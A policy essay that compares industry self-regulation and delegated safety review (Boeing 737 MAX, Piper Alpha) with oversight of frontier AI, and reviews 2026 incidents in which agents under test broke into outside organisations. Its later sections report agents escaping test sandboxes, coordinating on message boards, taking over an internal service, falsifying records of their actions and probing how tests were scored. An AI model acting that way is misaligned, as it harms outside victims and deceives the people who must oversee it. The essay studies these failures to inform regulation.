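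Food safety rules require a meat processor to identify the points where bacteria could get into its products, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records that inspectors can check. The processor does the analysis because it knows its production line best. But inspectors then have to judge whether the resulting plan is any good, and staff may ignore even a sensible plan.

California's SB 53 is largely a law of this kind, since it requires a large developer to write and follow a safety framework. Frontier AI also fits the conditions Coglianese and Lazer describe, because developers work in different ways and nobody can yet measure the risk of catastrophe.

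Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that Responsible Care, a voluntary program, and Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, a compulsory federal rule on chemical accidents, both work by changing how companies manage themselves. Responsible Care asked companies to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans and train staff, much as a planning law would. Comparing the two might therefore help to show whether compulsion makes a difference.

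Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, estimated the effect of state laws that made factories plan how to cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts law of 1989, for instance, a factory must work out where and why it uses a toxic chemical and look for ways to use less, but it doesn't have to carry out the plan. Bennear compared about 31,000 plants across the country, in states with and without planning laws.

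Plants covered by the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more than other plants, but the effect was no longer detectable after about six years. The most likely explanation is that planning made managers notice cheap improvements they had overlooked, leaving them fewer to find in later plans. States that pass such laws may also differ from other states in ways that affect pollution, and the plants reported their own releases.

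Bennear's study and King and Lenox's study used the same federal pollution data, which makes their results easier to compare. Releases fell faster where a law required planning, but not where companies had promised it through their trade association. The studies covered different industries and used different methods, so legal force may not explain the whole difference. If AI follows the same pattern, safety frameworks will do the most good in the first few years after a developer has to write one. After that, regulators would have to raise the standard to get much more from them.

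### What the aviation regulator handed to Boeing

Management-based rules leave the analysis to the company. Aviation regulators go further and let some of the company's employees approve its work on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on this delegation for more than 50 years because it has limited staff and aircraft have become more complex. Its own staff are supposed to concentrate on new or safety-critical features.

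This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a piece of flight control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had not told pilots that it existed.

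According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the 737 MAX, it had delegated 79 of 91. Several inquiries concluded that the FAA should have kept some of these tasks.

The employees who acted for the FAA still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any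 of the four told the FAA. In 2016 another employee with this role raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The FAA never heard about those concerns, and no rule required anyone to pass them on.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In 2013 its staff decided not to emphasise the software as a new function, because emphasising it could mean more certification work and pilot training. The certification rules made this easier because Boeing could present the MAX as the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed. AI developers could face a similar temptation under Google's plan for an industry regulator, which would require a safety attestation only for a "substantially new" model and so give a developer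 a reason to call its next model an update.

The FAA could penalize Boeing, but the penalties were small relative to the company's profits. In 2015 Boeing settled two enforcement cases and 11 other investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it didn't improve. Its gross profits between 2010 and 2015 were more than $80 billion.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but government auditors found some of the same weaknesses. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This should worry anyone designing AI audits, because an auditor who checked only whether the FAA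 and Boeing had followed the procedure would have passed the aircraft.

The FAA delegated heavily between 2010 and 2018, when American airlines had only one passenger death, so delegation alone doesn't explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The problem was that the FAA delegated judgement on a new safety-critical feature that its own staff didn't understand. In December 2020 Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA has also accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, but the DOT Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight of Boeing could reliably identify the next serious problem.

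### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry also relies on companies to analyse their own risks, but an official body decides whether the analysis is good enough. Britain adopted this system after Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework. A government inspector had visited a month earlier and missed the weaknesses in how the platform managed maintenance. He worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production.

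Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended two main changes in 1990. The operator of each installation should have to write a safety case, and the Health and Safety Executive, a separate body with no interest in oil production, should take over regulating offshore safety. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Under regulations passed in 1992, a company may not operate an installation until the executive has accepted its safety case. The company must show that it has identified how a major accident could happen and has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors then visit to check whether staff follow the safety case.

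Both the offshore regulator and the FAA relied on the companies they regulated for most of the technical work. The main difference is that Boeing employees approved much of the work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, whereas an offshore company argues its safety case to an official who can reject it. The safety case also covers the whole installation, including how one shift hands over to the next, so the company can't limit the review to the latest change.

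Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since then, and large leaks of oil and gas became less common. As with INPO, though, there is no comparison group. Disasters of that size were rare before 1988 too, and equipment has improved.

A safety case can also fail badly when the people writing it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and should have caught the danger. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that has released several models without disaster could make the same mistake.

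### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on an outside threat and on impartial checks of whether members comply. The cases above broadly support him. INPO, the California inspectors and the offshore regulator could all impose real consequences on a careless company, directly or through another body. Responsible Care had no such power in practice. The FAA formally had it but depended on Boeing to tell it when to use it. Frontier AI developers face a serious outside threat in Europe but only a weak one in the United States.

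Only six companies signed the accord, which is encouraging because inspectors could get to know each of them well. But INPO's methods depended on engineers from one company walking freely around another's plant. AI developers compete fiercely, and such visits would expose their trade secrets, so independent evaluators would probably have to do the inspections instead.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Nash found that trade association codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, and AI increasingly fits that description. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, legislators proposed rules for every frontier developer. But a customer who loses trust in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, so one developer's accident may help its rivals. The chemical industry's record also suggests that a trade association can protect its members' reputation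 by changing public opinion instead of the companies' conduct, as King and Lenox point out.

AI is furthest from meeting the measurement condition. The nuclear industry couldn't measure the chance of a meltdown well either, so it tracked emergency shutdowns, which were common enough to count. The nearest equivalent in AI may be how often agents take unauthorised actions. The UK's AISI published such a figure for its own accident in July. If every developer reported a rate from comparable tests, a regulator could see who was improving, although developers might then train models to do well on those tests.

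The last condition is a regulator that understands the technology and can act on what it finds. The NRC could do both, but no single public body yet does so for frontier AI.

These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how much each condition matters. The California inspections reduced injuries even though the companies weren't part of a small industry and didn't share much of a reputation, while the 737 MAX crashes involved an industry with only two large manufacturers.

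| Case | Sanction | Measurable outcome | Few firms | Shared reputation | Capable regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No: expulsion possible but never used | Yes: toxic releases, though the codes set no target | No | Yes | None enforced the codes |
| INPO | Yes: peer pressure, insurance costs and the NRC | Partly: emergency shutdowns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California inspections | Yes: fines and orders to fix hazards | Yes: injuries | No | Little | Yes |
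| State planning laws | Yes, for failing to plan | Yes: toxic releases | No | Little | Varied by state |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Weak: small fines | Only after a crash | Yes | Little | No, on MCAS |
| North Sea after Piper Alpha | Yes: no operation without an accepted safety case | Partly: oil and gas leaks | Fairly few | Partly | Yes |
| **Frontier AI, December 2026** | **EU: yes, though untested. US: weak** | **Not for catastrophic risk; possibly for unauthorised actions by agents** | **Yes** | **Partly** | **Partly: expertise and power sit in different bodies** |

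## Who found, reported and acted on the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI were testing acted against outside organisations without permission. These incidents are the beginnings of an accident record for frontier AI. They are too few to give a reliable accident rate, but they show who noticed, how quickly they told others and who could stop the agents.

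### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and its monitoring detected the intrusion within days. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own computers.

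OpenAI at first thought it might be a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation. On 20 July that investigation connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. That was quick, but OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

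OpenAI had also missed several chances to act earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

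According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board that followed, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period had started on 5 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. If it had started on 20 July, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI told the public. So the definition of an incident would have mattered more than the length of the deadline. Even an early report would have helped only if the officials reading it had seen a danger that OpenAI's own leaders had missed.

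OpenAI acted within days of understanding what had happened. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, though on 29 July it found another version still running. Only OpenAI could switch off the agents, although Hugging Face could block them from its own systems.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs in which its models had got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified the organisations on 27 July, although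 it couldn't immediately reach one of them, and published its account on 30 July.

The two organisations that were reached had not noticed anything. In one of the three incidents, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems before the public registry's security checks removed it. In the third, the model identified its target as real and stopped, whereas an older model had carried on after identifying the same thing in its own test.

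Anthropic published an embarrassing account within a week of finding the problem, although neither of those two organisations had complained and California's reporting law apparently didn't apply. This is the best evidence in the 2026 record for trusting developers. But Anthropic hadn't looked for the problem until a rival was in trouble, and by then the first intrusions were about three months old.

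The case is less encouraging for outside evaluators. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run hacking tests, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular meant that they did, and neither company noticed.

Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Cases at Meta and Google were reportedly also linked to the evaluator Irregular. If so, a fault at one evaluator may expose several developers at once, which would be a risk for any licensing system with only a few approved auditors.

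### Slower disclosures

Other incidents involving OpenAI took longer to come out. In early September, Reuters linked the company to a case in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had not disclosed it. OpenAI's agents also reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The company reportedly knew by August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. If those dates are right, it waited at least ten days, compared with less than a day for Hugging Face. It may have needed time to confirm what had happened, but the Australian government could have used that time to check its systems.

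Public testers can be slow to notice misbehaviour too. In AISI's accident in July, it went on for up to three days. AISI had published its incident report within about a month, by 26 August, when Wijk and colleagues cited it.

The table counts days from the start of each event, and gives a range where only the month is known.

| Event | Who detected it | Days to disclosure | Legal duty to report | Action by the company or tester | Government action |
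|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Victim: 9, though it already knew of the attack. Public: 5 from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI. Authorities: 5 at most, from Hugging Face | California: no, according to a state official. EU: OpenAI has reported test escapes | Stopped the test and shut down the main model | California investigation; EU requests for information |
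| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic, 24 July | Victims: 88–117 for the two reached first. Public: 91–120. Authorities: date unknown | California: apparently not. EU: Anthropic has reported test escapes | Stopped all hacking tests | EU requests for information |
| OpenAI's agents and a German website, May | Unclear; Reuters made the link public | Public: about 3–4 months. Others: unknown | California: no, according to Mission Local | Unclear | Unclear |
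| OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal, June (reported dates) | OpenAI apparently knew by August | Victim and authorities: 72–101. Public: unknown | Unclear | Told the Australian government | Unclear |
| AISI's hacking test, 25–28 July | AISI staff responded to an alarm after up to three days | Public: about a month at most. Others: unknown | The UK has no frontier AI law | Stopped every run; approached METR | AISI is itself a public body |
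| OpenAI's agent and an outside chatbot, 20 September | Apparently OpenAI | Public: within 10 days. Others: unknown | Unclear | Paused much of its work on its most capable models | Unclear |

### What officials knew and could do

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had written in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law's category for deceptive models might apply, but at that time the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

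Sixteen days after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. They found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These findings strengthen the case that the agents used deception, though a lawyer would still have to show that it made a catastrophe more likely. They also support Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law, that a developer may need to investigate before anyone can tell whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even where nobody has been hurt.

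In the two cases with the fullest accounts of the response, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the tests themselves. Officials mostly asked questions afterwards. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI with little success. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement might have led to further action, but the company's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

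The House's new AI safety caucus plans to help assess the causes of future incidents. Lau and colleagues report that it would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. These contacts may be useful in an emergency, but a company can refuse to talk. Democrats also plan, once they control Congress, to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Their committees will then be able to issue subpoenas.

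### What METR could see

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days over three visits. They read the agents' messages, examined about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

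The reviewers depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence. They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a much broader set. They estimate that they eventually saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

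The three reviewers had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the final report. The reviewers say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

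OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was less important. If the reviewers are right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

But the review could not settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. The agreed review period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the signs in May, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The reviewers stand by their conclusions, but write that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

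In late July, shortly before the review began, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of company assurance can fairly say that developers identified their own models as the cause in the two best-documented cases, and published far more than California's law required. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped their tests quickly once they understood the problem. But people inside OpenAI had seen most of the warning signs before 19 July and did not put them together, which undermines the claim that a developer's closeness to its systems is enough to assure their safety.

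Supporters of binding rules have good evidence that disclosure was uneven and sometimes late. The incidents offer less support for requiring approval before deployment, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report problems in internal tests could have helped if it had applied before an outsider was harmed. However, there is no sign that a public authority was the first to find any of the developers' incidents in the table, and AISI's accident is a reason not to assume that officials would run the tests more safely.

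An evaluator inside OpenAI might have challenged the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Hugging Face caught the attack with its own monitoring, which is encouraging for those who would place assurance with the organisations that use AI. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first are a discouraging example. It would be unreasonable to expect every small company to defend itself against experiments it has never heard of.

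### The incidents nobody found

These arguments all rely on incidents that somebody found and disclosed. METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though these weren't necessarily attacks on outsiders. Nobody knows how many intrusions remain undiscovered, or how many a company has found but not disclosed.

The table can't establish that developers usually disclose what they find, because any cases they concealed would be missing from it. The typical delay is probably longer than these dates suggest, because the incidents that take longest to emerge are the most likely to be missing. But the Anthropic case is well documented, and it alone shows that a model can break into a company during a test without the developer, the evaluator or the victim noticing for months.

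Published counts are also a poor way to rank developers. Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted a wider range of behaviour, so the difference is weak evidence of which organisation is more careful. A developer that never reread its old test runs would have reported no incidents.

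An outside reviewer could estimate how much is missing by choosing old test runs at random from every developer and checking them in the same way. The sample would have to be large because serious intrusions seem to be rare. At Anthropic's rate, a reviewer who checked 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of finding any.
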